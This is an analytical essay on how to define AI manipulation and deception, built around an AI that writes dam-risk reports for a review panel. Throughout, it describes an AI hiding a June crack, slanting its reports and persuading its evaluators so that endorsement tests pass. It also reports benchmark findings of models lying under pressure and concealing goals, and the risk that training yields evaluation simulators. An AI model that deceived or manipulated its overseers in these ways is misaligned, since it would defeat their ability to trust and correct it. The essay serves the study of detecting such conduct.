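The right-hand column matters most, because an AI that can change people's answers can pass any test that consists of asking them.

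### Telling people how the AI influenced them

Some influences stop working once people know about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when it is described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than when it is described as having a 10 per cent fatality rate. A patient who learns that her surgeon picked the wording for its effect can see that both figures describe the same risk, and decide again. If she no longer wants the operation, the disclosure test has detected a real fault in her consent, which depended on the wording.

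Other influences still work after they are disclosed. Nagging works on people who know they are being nagged. If an AI has changed the panel's standards, disclosure is also unlikely to make the members object. Suppose it has persuaded them that a good report leaves out figures that would only alarm its readers. When they learn that the AI left out such figures and taught them not to mind, they may approve of both.

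In a similar case, a commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* proposed telling an AI to admit anything its users might consider manipulative. An AI that loved pink ponies would then admit to presenting possible futures in ways that made ponies look good, and the user could tell it to stop. Another commenter replied that such an AI could steer the user away from asking, arrange for someone else to ask, or change its plans in advance so that the honest answer sounded harmless.

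Like Bernard Williams's test, this one works better when someone other than the AI explains its influence to the members, preferably before their standards have had time to shift. Even then, an observer learns more when members drop a belief than when they keep it, because the AI may have shaped the standard by which they judge the explanation.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Testing for later endorsement helps detect pressure that wears off. A member who clears B because the AI has spent all afternoon reminding her of ruined farmers may regret it a week later. But people who were manipulated can still approve of the influence in hindsight. The encyclopedia imagines a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens new careers to her and makes her better at critical reflection. She may well be glad afterwards, for good reasons. In worse cases, such as the novel that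 turns altruists into egoists, the influence itself produces the approval.

One could instead ask for approval beforehand. A commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that people consent to therapy and coaching, and thought that this consent turns manipulation into guidance. Another objected that a fair number of people who agree to coaching later feel that the coach manipulated them. These people had based their consent on a wrong prediction about the coach.

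A more exact proposal in the same discussion uses a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about trusting one's future opinions. In symbols, a person trusts a way of changing her mind about a statement *s* if

P_now(*s* | P_later(*s*) = *x*) = *x*.

The commenter calls a panel member's change of mind about a statement *s* legitimate if, on learning that she would end up with confidence *x* in *s*, she would adopt that confidence now. Suppose she is 50 per cent confident that an old gauge is accurate. If she learned that comparing it with a new one would leave her 90 per cent confident, she would move to 90 per cent straight away, but if she learned that a night's drinking would have the same effect, she would stay at 50. Many people refuse heroin for a similar reason, although they know they would enjoy it and want more.

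This version relies on what people think before the influence starts, so later brainwashing can't produce the approval. But the member has to know what the influence will involve. A description like "six months of seminars on risk" sounds trustworthy, and she might gladly defer to the person she would be after the seminars. The commenter conceded that what makes a change legitimate is probably as complex as human values. Byrnes replied that "legitimate" was a helpful word for a complicated set of wishes about learning from AI, but not an exact definition.

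### How the belief formed

The history test comes from philosophical work on autonomy. John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own only if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. He also required that nothing had impaired her ability to reflect.

This test works well against hidden influence on beliefs. Suppose the AI has stretched the scale on its pressure graphs a little each month, so that the peaks look smaller. Nobody in the group noticed, but every member would have objected if they had. Their belief that the pressure has settled fails the test, even if they have come to like the new graphs.

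The test has trouble when the influence changes what people would object to. Alfred Mele has discussed cases in which brainwashers replace a person's values overnight. She can review how she acquired her new values and, judging by those values, find nothing to resist. The test could instead be based on what she would have resisted beforehand, but then it would also reject corrections. For example, if the owners' publicist had convinced a member that cracks were a scare story, she would have resisted everything an honest AI told her about them.

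For Mele, it matters whether the new values bypassed the person's capacities for controlling her own mental life. That is a fact about the process, which nobody's approval can change. But it is hard to say how much bypassing is too much. According to the encyclopedia, if bypassing reason means something like hypnosis, hardly any everyday manipulation does it, but if any non-rational influence is enough, dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation. The AI's argument about old gauges would pass Mele's test on either reading, because it engages the members' reasoning throughout.

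### Would the method work for any claim?

If the AI could have used the same method to convince the panel of the opposite, its success is no evidence for the claim. Bribery, flattery and exhaustion can all win agreement to a false claim about as easily as to a true one. Researchers can measure whether a method has this flaw, without asking anybody to approve of the method, by assigning the claims the AI must defend. Experiments have already done this by having AI systems argue for both right and wrong quiz answers.

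The argument about old gauges also passes this test, because it can persuade people that the high readings came from faulty equipment but not that the spillway is sound or that the drains need cleaning. A method of persuasion that works for almost no other claim can still mislead people about this one.

Good methods can also fail the test. The panel would believe any pressure the engineer reported, so in a sense her method could convince them of any reading. But she isn't manipulating them, because she reports only what the gauge shows. The test therefore has to cover how a speaker chooses what to say as well as how listeners respond.

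Another commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed checking whether the outcome depends on the listener. An AI set on pink ponies will adapt its arguments to each person, even those who hate horses, so an observer can predict where the conversation will end without knowing who is listening. Predicting the result of honest counsel requires knowing something about the listener. The same words can be counsel or manipulation, depending on the speaker's reasoning. Someone who recommends a slot machine is giving counsel if he thinks a fault makes it pay out extra jackpots, but he is manipulating the player if he knows that the player will run out of money before the jackpot.

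The commenter admitted that good advice should sometimes lead different people to the same answer. It nearly always should for statement A, "the dam meets the safety limit", because the gauge reading is the same for everyone. Members can reasonably weigh the risks in statement B differently, so it would be more suspicious if all eleven agreed after talking privately with the AI.

### Would it have failed if the claim were false?

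The argument about old gauges finally fails under truth-sensitivity, if it would have persuaded the panel whether or not the gauges were reliable. One can also measure sensitivity by degrees, as the difference between how often the panel accepts fair reports and how often it accepts unfair ones:

S = P(accept | fair) − P(accept | unfair).

With the invented figures used earlier, S is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) without the argument and −0.02 (0.90 − 0.92) when the argument accompanies slanted reports. If a good explanation also accompanies accurate reports, S rises only to 0.05 (0.97 − 0.92). The members might feel equally sure of their verdicts in all three cases.

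This is the strongest of the six tests, because the AI can't improve its result by making people approve of its methods. Developers could run it directly for A by giving the AI a simulated dam that exceeds the limit and checking whether the panel still comes to believe that it doesn't.

The test has to cover the beliefs people form, not just the sentences they hear. An AI that never states a falsehood might write "all four spring inspections found no cracks". It would not have written this if one of the four had found a crack, so the panel's belief in the sentence is sensitive to the truth. But the members also conclude that no inspection this year found a crack. They believe this even though the June inspection found one, so that belief isn't sensitive to the truth.

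The belief that the AI is not deceiving the panel fails the test even when the AI is scrupulously honest, because the members would still hold that belief if a skilled AI were deceiving them. A defender can reply that the panel should test narrower beliefs, such as the belief that the archive holds no other inspection reports. This works for anything an outsider could check, but for B as a whole, someone still has to know which reports are fair before calculating S.

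### An AI that doesn't mind what people conclude

Byrnes considers an AI that gives people relevant information but has no preference about what they end up wanting. He thinks this idea fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation and has much in its favor. An AI plainly fails this indifference test if its training rewards it for reports that people accept.

Byrnes still rejects it, because he wants AI to discover surprising truths and explain them. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and tries another approach. He compares the AI he wants to a disagreeable nerd who is determined to make people understand. Such an AI has to consider what people will end up believing when it plans, and because beliefs and desires are entangled, its planning also involves what they want.

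A commenter suggested that the AI could try to help people understand an argument without trying to change their conclusion. If they fully understood it and still dismissed it, the AI would not try to get around their resistance. In the dam example, it would keep explaining the June crack until every panel member could say what the inspectors found and how they might be wrong. Then it would stop, however the panel meant to vote. This answers much of Byrnes's objection, but it doesn't settle which evidence the AI should explain. A panel could fully understand twelve reassuring studies without ever seeing the thirty worrying ones in the archive.

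Another commenter would allow exceptions for particular tasks. An AI could help people understand the questions they raised, without considering what they would do with the answers. If it wanted them to change a rule, it should leave a note giving its reasons instead of framing the discussion to favour the change.

Indifference to what people believe isn't enough, because a system that writes whatever keeps them reading can still leave them believing nonsense. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose account the encyclopedia describes, even treats a kind of carelessness as the mark of manipulation. On his account, a manipulator disregards whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the person it influences. An AI can satisfy both Klenk and the commenter if it cares about the quality of people's reasons but not about which conclusion they reach.

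### Byrnes's doubts about the concept

All six tests have counterexamples, and Byrnes thinks he knows why. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People intuitively picture an inner self whose wants are the ultimate source of a person's actions, with nothing earlier causing them.
2. On this picture, someone has manipulated a person when her action traces back to his will and not to hers.
3. In fact, her wants always have earlier causes, such as her biology, her circumstances and what other people have told her.
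4. So the better an observer can model those causes, the less sense it makes to ask whose will an action came from.

If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people feel that Bob was the one who acted, using Ahmed as an instrument. Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. He points out that books have titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not titles that offer to teach manipulation. A capable AI might likewise describe its work as helpful counsel while gradually shifting people's norms.

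He currently guesses that manipulation has no exact definition, or at least none that would help control an AI. He is writing about a hypothetical AI with motives modelled on the human brain's and declines to comment on language models.

The conclusion is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish it. A confused concept can still have a sound replacement. Byrnes accepts this, since everyday ideas about physics are also partly wrong, yet many correspond imperfectly to exact concepts. One commenter made the same point about wanting. Control theory has an exact account of what it means for a system to control something, and this account doesn't require an uncaused self.

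Another commenter described deception without mentioning free will. In this description, one party says false or partly true things that predictably give the other false beliefs, and the other then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes answered that ideas about free will still affect the associations people have with these words, even where a particular example doesn't depend on it. For deception, the commenter seems to have the stronger argument, because a belief can be false regardless of whose will produced it. Byrnes's doubts are a bigger problem for conditions such as "free from manipulation", which many versions of the group-verdict standard rely on.

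Max Harms didn't mention free will either when he distinguished values from plans. In his reply to Byrnes, he based the distinction on dividing the mind into a model of the world and a part that judges outcomes. Byrnes said he had no good idea how to build such an abstract distinction into an AI's motives. The distinction also doesn't separate wise counsel about values from brainwashing, since both change the part of the mind that judges outcomes.

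In 2022 Jacob Cannell proposed that AI should maximise human empowerment, roughly people's ability to achieve whatever goals they may have. Byrnes accused him of dismissing the problem that AI can manipulate those goals. Cannell replied that he had dismissed only technical objections to the mathematical definition of empowerment, and agreed that manipulable desires complicate any plan for alignment. He said that manipulating people might be the best way for an AI to serve their long-term potential, and compared this to the trade-offs parents face with children. Cannell thus treats manipulation as a drawback to weigh, but offers no way to identify it. That is little help to a regulator at the dam, because an AI that hides a crack for the panel's own good is still deceiving the panel.

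### Defining manipulation by reasons

Many philosophers define manipulation without mentioning free will or the target's approval. Claudia Mills, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, says that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. If the AI knows that the old gauges are reliable and argues that they are not, it is manipulating the panel on Mills's account, even if the members are grateful. If it would have made the same argument regardless of the gauges' condition, it is probably manipulating them on Gorin's account too. On Klenk's account, it may be enough that the AI never cared whether the gauges were faulty.

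Unlike most of the endorsement tests, these accounts don't let the AI change the verdict by persuading the panel, because persuasion doesn't make a bad reason good. But their supporters disagree about whose standard to use for a bad reason. Mills uses the influencer's, so an AI that sincerely misjudges the gauges is not a manipulator. Others use an objective standard. The encyclopedia also points out that these accounts need to specify which kind of reason matters, such as moral or prudential. Engineers can check whether the gauges work, but the panel was supposed to decide whether one high reading is a good reason for alarm as part of judging B.

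Most of the definitions also mention an intention, which makes them hard to apply to trained systems. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whatever increases purchases or votes. It could end up using tactics that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is to blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent this.

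Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a strict definition. Felicia Ackerman lists features that go with manipulation, such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, and argues that none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen thinks influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Ackerman and Cohen reach much the same conclusion as Byrnes by looking at the variety of cases, so his conclusion doesn't depend on his theory of free will.

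The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that manipulation can be defined precisely, but he thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against it. That is reasonable for human advertisers, because courts can respond to new tricks as they appear, but it is less reassuring for an AI whose training rewards it for finding gaps in the definition.

### Anthropic's definition

At least one developer has adopted an approximate definition. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, defines manipulation as an attempt to influence people's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Legitimate means include sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. The document allows appeals to emotion or self-interest if they are accurate and relevant, but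 not bribery or techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

"Bypass" has the difficulty already described, and someone has to judge what counts as "illegitimate". The requirement that emotional appeals be accurate and relevant is more useful, because it doesn't depend on whether people approve of the appeal. The essay about needless evacuations would meet the accuracy requirement, but its relevance to a report on cracks is open to dispute.

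Anthropic's definition of deception includes a test of endorsement. It covers attempts to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". Whether people hold a false belief does not depend on the panel's verdict, but the consent clause is close to the disclosure test, so a persuader could exploit it. If the AI had convinced the members that they were better off not knowing about high readings, they might consent to the omission with full understanding, and it would not be deceptive under this clause. A separate passage closes much of this gap by saying that Claude must never try to create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, with no exception for consent.

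Anthropic wants Claude to apply the constitution's broad principles with judgment rather than treat it as a rigid legal document, so much depends on what Claude learns to regard as legitimate. Byrnes discusses a similar approach, in which an AI learns people's overall sense of which interactions are good and bad. He expects this approach to seem obvious to readers who work on language models, but for the kind of AI he studies, his worry about drifting human judgment applies to it too.

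## Definitions based on what the AI believes

Most of the repairs so far keep somebody's judgment of the AI in the definition, so an AI that can change that judgment can change what counts as deception. The alternative is to leave the judgment out and say that an AI deceives someone when it intentionally causes them to hold a false belief that it does not hold itself. If the AI knows about the June crack and writes its report so that the panel will think there is no crack, it deceives them, whatever they conclude about statement B, "this report gives a fair picture of the risks".

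### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

Ward and colleagues put this idea into mathematical form in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They use structural causal games, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The variables in a diagram are facts about the world, the agents' decisions and the agents' payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

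1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention here depend only on behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false. An agent intends an outcome if it chose one policy over another because of that outcome, meaning that it would have been willing to take the other policy if the outcome had been certain anyway.

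Suppose, with invented payoffs, that the AI at the dam gets 2 points if the panel keeps the reservoir full and 1 point if its report matches the readings. The pressure is over the limit in one week out of ten. The AI always sends a reassuring report, and the panel keeps the reservoir full unless the report contains a warning. Consider a week when the pressure is over the limit, and let φ be "the pressure is within the limit".

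- The AI intends to affect the panel's decision. Reassurance earns it 2 points and a warning only 1. If the panel were certain to keep the reservoir full, a warning would earn 3 points and the AI would send one.
- The panel believes φ. It keeps the reservoir full, as it would after seeing a low reading, and it would have lowered the water after seeing the high one.
- The AI doesn't believe φ. It sends the same report whatever the pressure, so its reports don't depend on φ at all. If it also opens the relief drains because of the high reading, it is acting on the opposite belief.

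The AI has therefore deceived the panel. Later persuading all eleven members that the report was fair would not change that, so the collapse argument fails against this definition. The last clause also covers Michael, who persuaded Gertrude that a bridge was safe without having any idea whether it was.

Sahbane and colleagues used two tiny games to test two ways of applying the definition in training. One method removes the AI's influence on the other player during training, so that the AI has nothing to gain by deceiving. This worked in a game about bluffing, but the AI learned nothing in a game where it could score only by advising the other player. The other method, called shielding, checks each new policy against the definition and rejects the deceptive ones. It found the best honest policy in both games. But the check went through every possible state of the game, which nobody could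 do for a real dam, and the researchers had to specify which proposition φ to check.

### States weaker than human beliefs

Many people doubt that AI systems have beliefs or intentions. In the draft paper *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann (2026) tries to avoid this dispute by using weaker states called g-beliefs and g-desires. A system has the g-belief that *p* and the g-desire that *q* if these states together have the function of producing behaviour that tends to bring about *q* when *p* is true. The system must also be able to combine them with other g-beliefs and g-desires to produce different behaviour.

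A thermostat has a g-belief about the temperature and a g-desire for the target, and changing either can switch the heating on or off. A table has no g-beliefs or g-desires, because it can't act differently when circumstances change. A state has a "function" if it exists because a designer wanted its effects or because training rewarded them. A g-belief can therefore be false, as when a thermostat misreads the temperature.

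In Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone about *p* if *p* is false, the system g-believes that *p* is false, and its behaviour makes the person believe *p*. The behaviour must also result from the system's g-desire that the person believe *p* and its g-belief that acting this way will make them believe it.

Definitions based on what the AI believes exclude honest mistakes, which definitions based on a statement's effects often count as deception. Suppose a language model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, although there isn't one. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post. This statement is deceptive under Tarsney's definition, because the user would reject the belief if she had all the relevant information. It isn't strategic deception under Thormann's definition, because the model g-believes what it tells her.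 Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not strategic deception.

The stricter conditions also mean that fewer reports count as deceptive. An AI that writes reassuring reports without keeping track of the pressure has no g-belief that the pressure is too high, so it can deceive the panel on Ward's definition but not on Thormann's. Thormann also excludes reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead. If training has merely given the AI a habit of leaving out high readings, that would be a reflex too. Thormann argues, plausibly, that a system that adapts to what each listener is likely to believe will deceive more successfully and is therefore more dangerous. But a habit that training has refined on thousands of panels could mislead the next panel just as badly.

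### Comparing what models say with what they believe

Researchers have begun to measure honesty in this sense. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test whether language models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can verify, and the procedure has three steps:

1. A prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass.
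2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same fact three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, two indirect questions check that the model's answers are consistent.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares them.

The model has lied if its answer under pressure differs from its neutral answer, but not if it evades the question or gives inconsistent neutral answers. Comparing the neutral answer with the truth measures accuracy separately.

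Ren and colleagues evaluated 30 models from early 2025 or before. In the main results, no model was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, and lie rates ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A test of accuracy alone would have made these models look more trustworthy.

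Some later models score much higher. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45 per cent for most of the models it compares but 88.3 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, counting only cases where the model's belief was identifiable. It is unclear how well such scores predict behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a game as a secret impostor, and found no statistically significant relation. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and winning takes skill as well as a willingness to lie.

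*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares ways to make models more honest and to detect their lies. It defines a lie as any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not the model means to mislead anyone. One of its five test settings comes from MASK. In the others, a model gives wrong answers when a user seems to intend harm, does badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password, follows coded instructions but denies knowing about them, or hides a goal it acquired in training. Because honesty matters most where developers can't check the answers, the researchers didn't let any technique learn from labelled examples in the test settings.

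Without any intervention, the models answered honestly 27 per cent of the time on average. Further training on honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception raised this to 52 per cent, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 per cent. The model with a hidden goal answered honestly only 36 per cent of the time after the training.

The researchers scored each lie detection method by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5. Quoting a model's statements back to it and asking whether they contained falsehoods scored 0.82, or 0.88 when using a model with the honesty training. The models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies in other contexts, so this method may work less well on models that lie more consistently. The researchers dropped probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's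 internal activity for signs of falsehood, after they did poorly in early tests.

Steering, or directly altering a model's internal activity, also did worse than training and prompting. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering raised one Llama model's honesty on MASK from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. The results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different models and Wang and colleagues averaged over harder settings.

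### Training a model to report what it knows

Developers want an AI to answer honestly even about things they can't check. Christiano and colleagues, whose foresight scheme depends on such answers, called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The natural plan is to reward correct answers to questions people can check and hope the AI is equally honest about the rest. But an AI can earn full reward either by reporting its own best guess or by predicting what its evaluator will believe.

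Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this plan can't guarantee honesty. In their framework, an answer is honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. They assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the AI makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that the developers' feedback depends only on what the developers can observe. Their main result also assumes that training has no preference among agents that do equally well in it. They reach three conclusions:

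- In suitable environments, an AI with enough ability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers looks promising.
- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers the evaluator would believe.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

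Suppose an engineer grades 1,000 answers about water pressure. If every grade is correct, an honest AI and an evaluation simulator both score 1,000. If she always misreads one type of gauge and so marks 50 true answers as wrong, the simulator still scores 1,000, but the honest AI scores 950. When someone asks after training about a crack that nobody can inspect, the honest AI reports what it thinks, while the simulator reports what the engineer would think.

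If the panel is the evaluator, a simulator will say that B is true whenever the panel would believe it. Trying to train an AI to report its beliefs can therefore produce one that follows the panel's verdict.

The result shows that training may fail, but not how often. It covers training that relies only on behaviour, so it may not apply to a method that looks inside the AI and favours honest agents. The last conclusion wouldn't apply if the evaluator could judge every situation correctly, though this is unrealistic for a large dam. Dropping the assumption of shared variables would make the problem harder, because it may be unclear what an honest answer is when the AI has no concept that matches the question.

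### Checking a reading of the AI's beliefs

A method for reading beliefs from an AI's internal activity is useful only if people can check whether it works. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that checking requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently don't have enough of these. To label an example, they need to know what the model believed at the time, which is what the method is supposed to reveal.

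A prompt meant to make a model lie may change its beliefs instead. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. They think Gemini had probably changed its belief about itself, in which case calling itself Qwen wasn't a lie. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

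The model may also be playing a part. In one MASK scenario, it is a secret agent who must tell the US president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked larger and newer models about such prompts, the models usually rated them as unlikely to occur in real use. A novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying, and some of the responses counted as lies in MASK may likewise be fiction.

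Ren and colleagues have some contrary evidence. They asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statements had been true, and its answers matched the researchers' labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This suggests that the model could usually recognise its false statements, though it doesn't show that the model meant anyone to believe them.

Sometimes a model writes out its plan to mislead someone, which makes the deception easy to label. But if we relied only on these cases, we would label a model as honest whenever it deceived without writing out a plan. Smith and colleagues think the most convincing evidence is an action that contradicts what the agent says. A system that only chats has few opportunities to act, but the AI at the dam also operates the drains, so we can compare what it does with what it says. The table lists ways to check what that AI believes.

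| Possible belief | What can anchor the label | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure is over the limit | Developers set the pressure in a simulation, and the AI opens the drains | Whether it behaves the same way at a real dam |
| An inspection found a crack | Developers put the inspection report in the AI's files, and it schedules a repair | Whether the crack played any part in what it wrote |
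| The panel will think there is no crack | The AI words its report differently when the panel already knows | Whether it is following a plan or a habit |
| The report is fair | Its separate factual claims | Whether the emphasis is fair |

Wang and colleagues' coded instructions are a good example of such an anchor. The researchers knew what the instructions said, and the model obeyed them, which showed that it could read them. When it denied knowing about them, no human verdict was needed to show that the denial was false. The researchers were less sure about the model with a hidden goal, because nobody knows how well a model understands its own goals. Even in their artificial settings, they couldn't always be confident that the labels were right.

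For the first two beliefs in the table, the circularity is largely gone, because developers can set the facts and watch what the AI does without listening to its arguments. For fairness, the definition is no longer circular, but the AI can still persuade the labellers. A labeller who has accepted the argument about old gauges may wrongly conclude that the AI sincerely considers the report fair. Her mistake doesn't change what the AI believes, so someone else can still correct the label. But no experiment has yet shown that a method that works on simple lies also works on an AI that plans to avoid detection.

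### What these definitions leave out

Statement B doesn't fit well into any of these definitions. Propositions in Ward's framework are built from variables with definite values, and "the report is fair" has no definite value until somebody supplies a standard. Narrower propositions about the inspections would fit, but they don't settle how alarmed the panel should be. If "fair" only means "acceptable to the panel", an AI that has persuaded the panel can assert B sincerely. MASK avoids these problems by excluding omissions and matters of opinion, so it doesn't test the kind of slanted report that B is about.

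Under these definitions, an AI that sincerely says something false is not deceiving anyone. This matches ordinary usage, but it doesn't help a panel that keeps a dangerous reservoir full because the AI made a mistake. It also creates the loophole Evans and colleagues noticed in honesty rules, which is that training may push a system into believing whatever it benefits from saying.

Thormann's account explains how that could happen. A g-belief exists because it was useful in training, and a false one can be useful. For example, a chat system might do well in training by g-believing that all its users' ideas are brilliant. An AI rewarded for accepted reports could likewise come to treat the old gauges as unreliable because doing so makes its reports more persuasive. If it also ignored them when running the dam, it would believe its own slant and wouldn't be deceiving the panel. Developers could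 make this less likely by also rewarding the AI for accurate pressure forecasts, but no similar forecast would correct its view of how much a report should include.

Someone also has to choose which false beliefs to check. The intention clause removes many of them. One panel member wrongly inferred that the dam would survive an earthquake, but the AI gained nothing from her mistake and would have written the same report without it. The clause doesn't remove the engineer's "big wall", because she intends the schoolchildren to believe it. Calling that belief harmless requires a judgment about what they need to know. For a risk report, people like the panel would make that judgment.

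### Using the verdict as evidence

A mixed position defines deception by the AI's beliefs and intentions and uses the panel's verdict as evidence of them. This form of the evidential reading has the advantage of specifying what the verdict is evidence of. For instance, the panel can notice that a report oddly omits June, which is a reason to check what the AI knew about June.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of evidence could work together. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 reports are deceptive, and a belief-reading method flags 80 per cent of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the rest, which is about the rate at which most of Wang and colleagues' detectors flagged answers to ordinary questions. That makes 16 correct flags and 49 false alarms, so a flagged report has about a 25 per cent chance of being deceptive.

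In the earlier figures, the panel rejected 70 per cent of slanted reports and 10 per cent of accurate ones. If slanted reports are the deceptive ones and the panel's mistakes are independent of the method's, a report that the method flags and the panel also rejects has a 70 per cent chance of being deceptive. Once the AI adds its argument about old gauges, the panel rejects only 8 per cent of slanted reports, and that chance falls to 21 per cent, which is lower than if nobody had consulted the panel.

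The mixed position therefore still needs a panel that the AI hasn't persuaded, or at least an estimate of how much the AI has persuaded it. It also loses the main convenience of the group-verdict standard, that evaluators don't need to find out what the AI believes. A regulator would have to rely on methods for detecting an AI's beliefs that researchers have tested mostly on simple lies.

She would also need a separate rule for reports that mislead the panel but aren't deceptive, because the AI believes its own slant or has never considered whether it is true. The rule could resemble Evans and colleagues' standard for negligent falsehoods and require the AI to include whatever a careful adviser would. This is workable for hidden inspections, since the archive shows what the AI left out. But somebody would have to decide how much alarm a careful adviser would express about a high reading,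 and the AI could try to persuade that person.
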